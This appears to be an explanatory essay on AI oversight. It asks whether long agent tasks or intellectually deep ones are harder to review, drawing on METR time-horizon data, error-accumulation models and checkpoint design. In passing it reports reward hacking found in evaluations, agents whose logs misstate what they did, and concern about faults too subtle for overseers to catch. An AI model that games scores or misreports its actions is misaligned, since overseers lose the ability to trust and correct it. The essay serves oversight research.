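# Is AI work harder to oversee when it is long or when it is intellectually deep?

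## What makes work long, what makes it deep, and what a reviewer must do

Overseeing an AI system means checking its work well enough to accept, correct or stop it, or, during training, to decide whether to reward it. A reviewer checks a chatbot's one-paragraph answer by reading it, but checking an AI agent's work is a bigger job. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line, a code editor or a web browser. It works through a task by taking an action, receiving the result and taking another, sometimes thousands of times. The full record of one run, including the agent's written reasoning, its actions and their results, is called a trajectory. A reviewer may read the whole trajectory, parts of it, or only the finished product.

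That reviewer can fail for two reasons. There may be more to read than anyone has time for, or there may be a single step that the reviewer would misjudge even with unlimited time. People often call both problems "hard to verify", but help with the reading may not help with the judging. A team with too many logs can hire more readers, look at a sample, or ask another model for a summary, but extra readers add little when neither they nor the team understand the key step of an argument. Scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge reliably unaided, covers both problems.

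Duration is how long a task is. Depth is how much expertise or insight a reviewer needs to judge one step correctly, however much time the reviewer has. By this definition, a task can be hard to do without being deep. For example, a large sudoku can take an hour of hard thought to fill in, but anyone who knows the rules can check the result.

### Working time, volume and delay

Duration itself needs taking apart, since people use "long" for at least three quantities.

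The usual measure of length is working time, the hours a skilled person would need to do the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses it as the basis for the best-known measure of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that working time is not the time an agent spends. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in one go a program that a person would build by trial and error, and they look fewer things up.

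A reviewer's workload depends on the length of the record, which can be much shorter or longer than the working time suggests. An agent that writes a day's worth of code in one attempt leaves a short trajectory, while one that struggles with a ten-minute problem can leave a very long one. METR's staff face a large volume of records whenever they test a model. They run the agent six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and then look for reward hacking, where the agent earns a high score in a way the designers did not want. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then check the flagged ones. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. This triage depends on the flags, because a hack that isn't flagged gets no second look.

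Oversight also depends on delay, the wait before anyone knows whether the work was any good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example, taken from MIT Technology Review, of choosing a new research direction. It may take years to learn whether a one-page proposal was right. The wait takes none of the reviewer's attention, but it removes the evidence that is easiest to use, which is whether the idea worked. Someone who has to approve the proposal today must judge its reasoning instead, so a long delay tends to make the review require more intellectual depth.

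### Expensive checks and unreliable checks

"Difficult to check" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that a check takes a lot of time and effort but gives the right answer, or that the check is unreliable, so the answer stays doubtful however much effort the reviewer puts in.

Repeated readings catch errors missed through inattention, but not errors the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise. Suppose a reviewer has a detection rate of 70%, meaning that one reading finds 70% of the real errors. If the misses are lapses of attention and each reading is independent, *k* readings find a share 1 − (1 − 0.7)^*k* of the errors, which is 91% after two readings and 97% after three. Now suppose instead that the reviewer recognises seven kinds of error in ten and lacks the knowledge to see the other three. The first reading again finds 70%, but further readings find nothing more. An experiment in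 which each reviewer reads once would give 70% in both cases, so its result can't show whether paying for more readings would help.

A reliable reviewer must also avoid false alarms, where they mark correct work as wrong. A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error, but will also reject all the correct work.

Whether a step is deep depends on who reviews it. A step in a tax calculation that baffles a programmer may be routine for a tax lawyer, and an organisation that can hire the lawyer then faces only the expense. Oversight remains hard when no available person can judge the work well, or when competent people disagree because the task has no clear criteria for success. Researchers call tasks of the second kind fuzzy tasks.

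*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists five properties that make a task verifiable. They divide fairly neatly along this line, though Wei was writing about training. Two concern speed: a check should take seconds, and many checks should be able to run at once. Two concern reliability, namely that everyone agrees what a good solution is and that the check closely tracks the solution's quality. The fifth, that one can easily rank many solutions from worse to better, matters more for training than for a reviewer who must say yes or no. Wei's "law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Grouping the properties makes sense for that purpose because slow checks and wrong checks both hurt training, but it is useful for an overseer to consider speed and reliability separately.

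### Four tasks

**Renaming a field across 400 files** is long and shallow. Suppose a company wants to change `customer_id` to `account_id` throughout its software. The reviewer has to look at every changed line, which at fifteen seconds a file means 100 minutes of dull reading. Nearly all of it requires only a beginner's knowledge of the programming language, and a machine can do most of it by searching for leftovers of the old name and running the program's tests. The danger is an exception, such as a file that sends the field to an outside partner whose system still expects the old name. The reviewer needs to know about the partner to spot the problem. Even a shallow task can contain a line that takes deeper knowledge to check, and that line is hard to find among 399 other files.

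**A one-page proof with a subtle gap** is the opposite case. Suppose the proof replaces the limit of a sequence of integrals with the integral of the limit. The step looks harmless and is often valid, but it fails when the *n*th function has height *n* strictly between 0 and 1/*n* and is zero everywhere else. Each function has integral 1, but the functions converge to zero at every point, so the integral of the limit is zero. A reviewer can read the page in ten minutes, but to reject the proof they must know that the step requires a condition and notice that the proof never establishes it. A reviewer without that knowledge could reread the page for a week and only become more confident in the proof.

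**A month-long research project** is both long and deep. Suppose an agent has to find out whether a new training method makes language models more honest, a job that would take a researcher a month. The reviewer has to check the paper, the code, the logs of every experiment and the runs left out of the paper. The reviewer also needs to know enough statistics to distrust a small difference, and enough about the field to tell whether the test measures honesty or only a cautious tone. Length and depth also make each other harder to deal with. In the first week, the agent may have thrown out forty test questions as "broken", which looks reasonable but is a problem if the main result depends on those forty. Someone has to find that decision in the records and see why it matters, and an assistant who summarises the records without seeing why it matters will leave it out.

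**A one-line fix** is usually neither long nor deep. For example, a loop stops one record too early, and the agent changes "less than" to "less than or equal to". The reviewer only needs to read that line and perhaps a dozen around it, then run the test that used to fail. This requires only ordinary knowledge of the programming language. But a single changed line in encryption code can be as deep as the proof, so the size of a change is a weak guide to how much thought it deserves.

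### What METR's time horizon measures

Nearly all the statistics about "long tasks" go back to METR's time horizon, so it is worth knowing what is in it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They paid skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks, timed them, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. They then ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each agent:

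p(success) = σ( β · (log *h* − log *t*) )

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The fit gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h*, the agent's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, so the predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter.

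The paper uses working time as a stand-in for difficulty, which partly reflects depth. Its three-second example task is to identify which of four file names belongs to a shell script. The nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. The eight-hour task is to speed up a trading simulator by writing custom code for graphics processors, with the aim of making it thirty times faster. The longer tasks also require more expertise, so a curve fitted to such tasks cannot show whether length or depth stops the agent.

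How long a task takes also depends on who does it. On a small set of METR's own programming issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A fix that takes a maintainer ten minutes would take a contractor fifty minutes to three hours, even though the change itself may be the same, because the maintainer already knows the code. AI agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times and lower than the maintainers' times would predict. For oversight, this means that work that would take a contractor a long time may be quick to review for someone who knows the code.

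METR's choice of tasks links length and depth even more closely. METR wants coherent units of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Its prototype of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. This rule is sensible for measuring agents, but it excludes the purest kind of work that is long without being deep, such as the 400-file renaming, which a manager could divide among forty people.

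The original suite leaves out work that takes deep thought to judge, because a program scores every task automatically against clear criteria. The eight-hour graphics task may be hard to do and hard to follow, but a speed test is enough to score it. A long time horizon therefore shows that an agent can do long work whose result is easy to check. It is weak evidence about what a human would need in order to read the trajectory, or to judge a result that no program can score. The difference between automatic scoring and human judgment is probably not small, because METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people score the work as a whole instead of leaving it to the program.

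Some analyses partly separate length from difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller increase in difficulty for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the time by ten. Tasks of equal length also differ a good deal in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

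Kwa and colleagues came closest to holding length fixed. They rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel or the environment kept changing, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Messiness is related to depth but isn't the same thing. All of these results concern how hard a task is for an AI to *do*. None of these analyses timed a reviewer or counted a reviewer's mistakes.

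### How long the tasks now are

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by the turn of the year the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours soon after. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours.

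*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a task suite that replaced its predecessors in November and includes much longer and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

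The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their level. Long tasks are expensive to time, so their lengths are often estimates. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the suite it released that January. Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the errors in human times were as large as the differences between people. A forty-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

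A more basic dispute is whether such figures describe ordinary work at all. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to be able to mark them, and compares them with what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. For September 2026, Naam reconstructs a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make the internal horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI capability, and METR did not measure it, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Still, one would expect some gap if passing a scoring program is easier than producing work that a colleague will accept.

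Parts of METR's new suite need human judges. In one task, the models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

### Which of the two is the problem today

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, worries that overseers will lose access to ground truth. As long as a person can read a transcript and see whether something is wrong with it, developers can find faults, fix them and look again. This process breaks down when a system is smarter than its overseers, because its actions may be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to catch. Hubinger thought in late 2025 that this had not happened yet. Some transcripts had grown long and complex enough that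 a model's help in reading them was really useful, but only "because it's doing a lot of stuff", not because the work was beyond human understanding. Checking took more effort but was still reliable, which Hubinger expected to change as models improved.

The longest time horizon has grown about eightfold in a year, from about five hours of human working time to about forty. That makes the part of Hubinger's diagnosis about expense more pressing but doesn't change the part about understanding. METR's researchers felt able to judge the evaluations that models designed for them, which fits Hubinger's picture. This support is mild, because the researchers rejected every design and so didn't have to pick a subtly flawed one out of a batch of good ones.

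Others hold that unreliable judgement is already the main problem. They argue that the work people most want to hand over, above all research, involves fuzzy tasks on which experts disagree today. The UK AI Security Institute has stressed this concern for alignment research in particular. If two competent reviewers cannot agree whether an experiment supports its conclusion, shortening the transcript will not resolve their disagreement. The models' weakness on judgement tasks fits this view, since reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer. However, models would show the same weakness if feedback on such tasks were merely slow and expensive, so the weakness cannot show which view is right.

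The two camps may also be talking about different checks. Hubinger asks whether a reader can tell that a model has misbehaved, while the other camp asks whether a reader can tell that the model's work is correct. Someone reviewing the month-long honesty project could be satisfied that the agent had not hidden or sabotaged anything and still not know whether to believe the result.

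## How errors build up over a long task

Suppose an agent takes *N* steps and makes an error at each with probability *p*. A reviewer finds a share *d* of the errors and has them repaired. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance that the finished work contains none is

P(clean) = (1 − p(1 − d))^*N*

Here p(1 − d) is the chance that a step goes wrong and the reviewer misses it. With 200 steps and an error rate of 1% per step, the work ends up free of errors about 13% of the time without review. A reviewer who catches half the errors raises that to 37%, and one who catches 90% raises it to 82%.

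A longer task has a larger *N*, while a deeper one has a lower *d* and probably a higher *p*, since agents also struggle with hard steps. The chance that the finished work has no errors depends almost entirely on *Np*(1 − *d*), the average number of errors left after review. To keep that chance the same on a task ten times as long, the reviewer must miss a tenth as large a share of the errors. Keeping it at 82% over 2,000 steps, for example, means raising the detection rate from 90% to 99%. If the reviewer's knowledge caps *d* at 0.7, even the 200-step task has only a 55% chance of ending with no errors.

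The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that every error is equally visible, and that the agent cannot repair its own mistakes. None of these assumptions holds for real agents, and the differences sometimes make the reviewer's job easier.

### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's measurements of AI agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of the time a human would need. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

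S(t) = 2^(−t/*h*)

where *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The model explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task.

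It also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to do them reliably. The horizon at success rate *s* is ln(*s*)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. That makes it about a third as long for 80% success and a seventieth as long for 99%. By this rule, an agent with a 50% horizon of forty hours would reach 99% only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less.

Ord drew the exponential curve over METR's charts for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well overall as METR's own curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. It fitted some agents better and others worse, and Ord called for a formal test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25, while a constant failure rate predicts 0.32. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 50% horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons,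 which is also more than the roughly threefold gap that a constant failure rate predicts.

A constant failure rate fitted human performance less well. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant rate would leave them with about 6% success at twelve hours, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, but also that the human data mix people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

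### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

The main objection to Ord's model is that the fitted failure rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

λ sets the time scale, and κ sets how the failure rate changes over time. If κ is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If κ is below 1, the rate falls, as it does for a newborn animal after its first weeks. If κ is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for humans. A Weibull curve also produces the wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons when κ is between about 0.6 and 0.8.

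In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate because the estimated Weibull shape parameter was below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. Agents would then do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks beyond their 50% horizon and worse on tasks well within it. The correction matters most where users want high reliability. METR's curve and the Weibull fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as that of METR's curve.

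METR's curve compares different tasks and doesn't follow one task from start to finish, so it doesn't give reviewers a reason to relax once an agent has got through the opening stages. If half of all tasks carried a 10% chance of failure per hour and the other half a 50% chance, agents would complete 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. The failure rate would seem to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% of remaining attempts in the second and 19% in the third. No task would get safer as it went on, but the easier tasks would make up a growing share of the successes.

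Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that if METR's curve has a slope β of at most 1, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce it exactly. So can tasks whose failure rate *rises* as the agent works. More data of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, because they all predict the same curve.

Running an agent several times on the same task can help show whether its failure rate changes as the task goes on. If the rate is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as likely as completing a two-hour task once, because both require two hours without a failure. If the rate rises during a task, completing the two-hour task is less likely. Zhao made this comparison on METR's public records and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the older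 of two data releases, the evidence pointed to a rising rate. In the newer release, the evidence pointed the same way for nine of the ten strongest models in the main analysis, but for none of them when Zhao kept only tasks that a person had been timed doing.

Zhao's method assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour, but the longer task may be a harder kind of task from the first minute. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes an explanation of this kind for the original curve, and its model fits the data about as well as Ord's. A Bradley–Terry score works like a chess rating. The agent and the task each have a score, and the gap between the scores determines the chance that the agent completes the task. In the simplest version, an agent with horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*). The 80% horizon is then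 a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nothing builds up over time in this model, because a task's length affects only its score.

So repeated runs don't separate length from depth either. To do that, researchers need to lengthen a task without making any step harder.

### Agents that copy their own mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a task that was long, counted in steps, but had almost no intellectual depth. They gave the models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and anyone who can add could check any turn.

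All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A model that stayed 99% accurate at every turn would have had an 86% chance, so the models were getting less accurate as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, the largest models were almost perfect, so the conversation's length did them little harm. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, and larger models were no less prone to this effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They argue that it happens because a language model learns to continue a text plausibly, and the plausible continuation of a text full of errors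 is another error.

Qwen3 models with "thinking" turned on, which reason at length before answering, were however as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Training may have taught them to aim for success instead of continuing a pattern of errors. They also couldn't see their earlier reasoning, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to past answers. Models without thinking did better when they could see only the most recent turns. Asking them to recheck their earlier answers was less reliable, because they made mistakes while rechecking and used up the space available for text.

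Leading models now reason before they answer, so self-conditioning in this simple form is probably a smaller problem than it was in 2025. It is harder to eliminate in real tasks, since an agent can't ignore the code it wrote an hour ago. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed labelled failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which poses research questions, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. These figures are rough because which step was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

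### Drift, cascades and repair

An early mistake can also do damage without making the agent less accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working in a simulated company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting was reasonable given what the agent believed, so a reviewer who read only those turns would have seen nothing wrong with any one of them, though the number of turns might have looked wrong.

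Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. They had Claude read each run in full and trace the failure back to its origin. They also sorted what happened between the origin and the failure into seven patterns, and a run could show more than one.

| Pattern | What happens | Failed runs showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The agent keeps a wrong belief or result and uses it again | 74 |
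| Observability debt | The record lacks the links needed to trace the failure | 44 |
| Repeated exposure | More steps bring more chances for an error | 38 |
| Drift | The agent moves away from its goal, plan or rules | 36 |
| Cascade | One error influences several later events | 23 |
| Resource exhaustion | The run uses up its budget of time, steps or money | 18 |
| External impact | The agent changes something outside itself that resetting the agent won't undo | 0 |

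The clean-work formula describes only repeated exposure. Contamination was about twice as common. The figure for external impact was zero because nearly all the chosen runs took place in test environments where the agents had nothing important to damage.

Where Wang and colleagues could measure it, the original error typically came 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came much later. The error appears early partly because the annotator looked for the earliest error that led to the failure. More surprisingly, 72% of the runs contained evidence against the error before the end, but agents almost never acted on it. In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong. The agent then usually changed its next action but kept the underlying belief, and no response fully removed the error.

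These findings are limited because an AI did the annotation and no human checked a sample. In cases that had human labels too, though, the AI placed the error's origin within one step of the point humans had marked as decisive 59% of the time. Many of the runs were also short, with a median of 9 steps in the larger group. A collection of failed runs can't show how often agents recover from errors, because it leaves out most runs with a successful repair. In the TrajDebug study, agents later repaired 61.9% of the sampled errors that were not critical to the outcome.

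Repairing errors can matter as much as avoiding them. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never repairs anything, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% survive. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers to show the effect and did not measure them.

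Self-repair leaves the reviewer fewer mistakes to find, but those that remain may be harder to spot. An agent is likely to fix the obvious ones, such as a bug that crashes the program, and miss subtler ones. A reviewer who catches 90% of the mistakes in uncorrected work might therefore catch a smaller share in work that the agent has already corrected.

Drift poses a different difficulty, because every step can be a sensible move towards the wrong goal. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe one way it can start in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long-running agents. When the record of a task grows too long, many systems replace the older part with a summary. A safety rule from the start of the task may seem irrelevant for hours, drop out of the summary, and be missing when the agent needs it. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the agent's current behaviour with its original instructions,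 not just check that each step follows from the last.

Chen and colleagues also point to Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly connected to the model's context window filling up. Chen and colleagues conclude that it is useful to start by assuming errors are independent, but that real runs tend to go either well or badly wrong.

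Because of such clustering, the average error rate doesn't determine how many runs are free of errors. At 1% per step, a 200-step run contains two errors on average, and if errors are independent, only 13% of runs have none. But the same average could come from ten errors in every fifth run and none in the others, in which case 80% of runs are free of errors. The bad runs would also be easier to spot, since a reviewer would only have to notice one of the ten errors to know something was wrong. That advantage disappears if all ten follow from one assumption that the reviewer shares.

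### When errors grow with the square of length

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a worst-case limit on this kind of build-up when a program learns to copy an expert. The program picks a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the situations the expert gets into, and each of *T* steps gets a penalty from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst. The program's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε.

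The bound grows with the square of the task's length because a mistake can happen at any step and can spoil every step after it. For example, a car trained only on a good driver's examples has no examples of driving at the edge of the road, so if it drifts there, it may not be able to steer back. With ε at 0.001, the bound is 10 fully bad steps over a task of 100 steps and 40 over a task of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the possible damage. This is an upper limit, and a learner that can recover from mistakes will do better.

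Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) showed how to avoid this quadratic growth with a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner attempts the task itself, and the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached. The learner then trains on these corrections and all earlier examples, and the process repeats. After enough rounds, the learner takes at most about *uT*ε′ extra bad steps over a task of *T* steps. ε′ is the error rate of the best policy the learner could have chosen, measured on the situations collected during training, and *u* is the most bad steps that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If *u* is 3 and ε′ is 0.001, the bound is 0.3 extra bad steps over 100 steps and 0.6 over 200.

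The linear bound depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, say by deleting the only copy of the data, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound becomes quadratic in *T* again. The learner must also be able to match the expert closely in the situations it reaches, or ε′ will be large. The expert must know the right action in all of those situations, however strange.

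DAgger shows that an expert's corrections can keep the effect of length under control, provided that the expert can judge the states the agent actually gets into. This condition assumes that depth doesn't prevent the expert from judging them. An experienced programmer may know exactly how to write a program from scratch and still not know what to do with the half-working one that an agent has produced after 300 steps.

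### Random and systematic failures

A reviewer also needs to know whether an agent would make the same mistake again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by giving models the same question many times, usually at least 30. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, as when the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

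Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors became. That comparison mixes length with difficulty, since models reason for longer about harder questions. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the *same* question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but the random share of their errors was still markedly larger. This comes closer to separating length from depth, but it doesn't prove that length causes the randomness, because a model may also write more after its reasoning has gone wrong.

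Larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions their errors became more systematic, while on the hardest ones the share of error that was random stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But because their measure is a share, it can rise while both kinds of error become rarer, and it does not capture how much harm a rare systematic failure could do.

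When failures are random, a reviewer can check for them easily by running the task again and comparing the results. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, with independent mistakes. The majority answer of 25 runs is then right about 85% of the time, and the reviewer can look more closely where the runs disagree. This needs no expertise in the subject, so it can help even when the question is deep. It is less useful for a week-long project, where every repetition takes another week of work, or for an action the agent can't take back, such as sending an email.

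This test does not work on systematic failures. If the model always gets the same 40% of questions wrong, a majority vote over 25 runs is right on 60% of the questions, the same as a single run. Agreement between runs may even make the reviewer too confident. Someone has to know enough to recognise the mistake. Once they have, they can look for it elsewhere and perhaps fix its cause.

Judging by METR's records, repetition may help less on agent tasks than the results on random failure imply. Zhao notes that when an agent attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if they had been independent. But an agent that can't do a task may still make a different mistake each time. Comparing its attempts would then warn the reviewer of trouble without producing a correct answer.

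## How often to check a task in progress

Checkpoint review, in which someone inspects a task at chosen points before it is finished, usually takes less work than running a week-long task twice. A review on Tuesday can keep a mistake from spoiling the rest of the week's work, provided the reviewer recognises the mistake and the agent can return to a state from before it.

### What happens at a checkpoint

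The system first saves the state of the work. For a coding agent, the state consists of the files, any databases the agent has changed, and its context, which is the text given to the model when it chooses its next action. Saving usually takes much less effort than reviewing, so a system can save after every step even if a person reviews the work only twice a day.

A reviewer checks a task in progress by comparing the work with the instructions. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip or filling in a spreadsheet. Most people looked at the result, searched the history from the beginning for the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from there. The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. For example,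 one log recorded a click on July 4th as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9th. A reviewer therefore needs to see screenshots, changed files and test results as well as the agent's account.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that a system can always cut the latest steps out of an agent's context, but can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the outside world. It can restore a deleted file if it kept a copy, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) experimented with files, databases and web browsers and found that recovery also depended on what had changed since the save. For example, if a colleague has edited the same file after the save, restoring the old version would erase those edits too.

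Little research on agents covers how to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had a way to undo outside effects such as payments.

### Actions that need approval first

If nobody can undo an action, the check has to come before it. *Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before an agent overwrites or deletes anything the system controls, and requiring human approval for irreversible actions outside the system, such as sending an email.

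Asking for approval is worthwhile when

p · d · H > a

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer notices, H is the harm and *a* is the cost of the approval. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of being wrong, the reviewer would notice half the time, and approval takes three minutes. Approval then pays if a mistake would cost more than ten hours of work. That rules out most routine emails and includes deleting a customer database. If the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise the mistake, d is zero and approval achieves nothing, however serious the harm.

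A system also has to identify which actions are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility, with rules that also depend on how the agent uses the tool. When they applied the rules to 2,158 recorded runs, their guard stopped the relevant action in all 29 runs with an identifiable attack, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes stopped it in 18. The guard added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs, which matters because people who get too many requests may stop reading them. The classes are less certain, since an AI-assisted reviewer's ratings matched theirs for only 75 of 148 tools.

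*POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out how to undo an action and shows the reviewer those steps before approval. In the earlier systems it discusses, a reviewer could inspect the recovery only after it had run. Even with the steps in advance, a reviewer who knows little about the system may still be unable to tell whether the steps would work.

### The best interval for work that can be undone

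For reversible work, a simple model shows how often to check. Suppose that a review takes *c* hours, errors occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, and a review always finds every error. The agent must redo everything it did after the error.

If the reviewer looks every *T* hours, the reviews cost *c*/*T* per hour of work. An error falls halfway between two reviews on average, so it wastes *T*/2 hours. The total cost per hour of work is

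c/T + λT/2

Frequent reviews make the first term large and rare reviews make the second term large. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + λ/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T* = √(2c/λ)

With a 15-minute review (*c* = 0.25) and one error every ten hours (λ = 0.1), T* is about 2.2 hours. Reviews and wasted work then take about 13 minutes per hour of work, split equally between them.

Computer engineers have long used the same formula to decide how often a machine should save its state in case it crashes. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, applied it to an IBM installation where failures came 14.7 hours apart on average and saving took 15 seconds. The best interval between saves was 21 minutes. A crash wastes the work done since the last save, and an agent's error wastes the work done between the error and the next check. In both cases, the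 average loss is half an interval of work.

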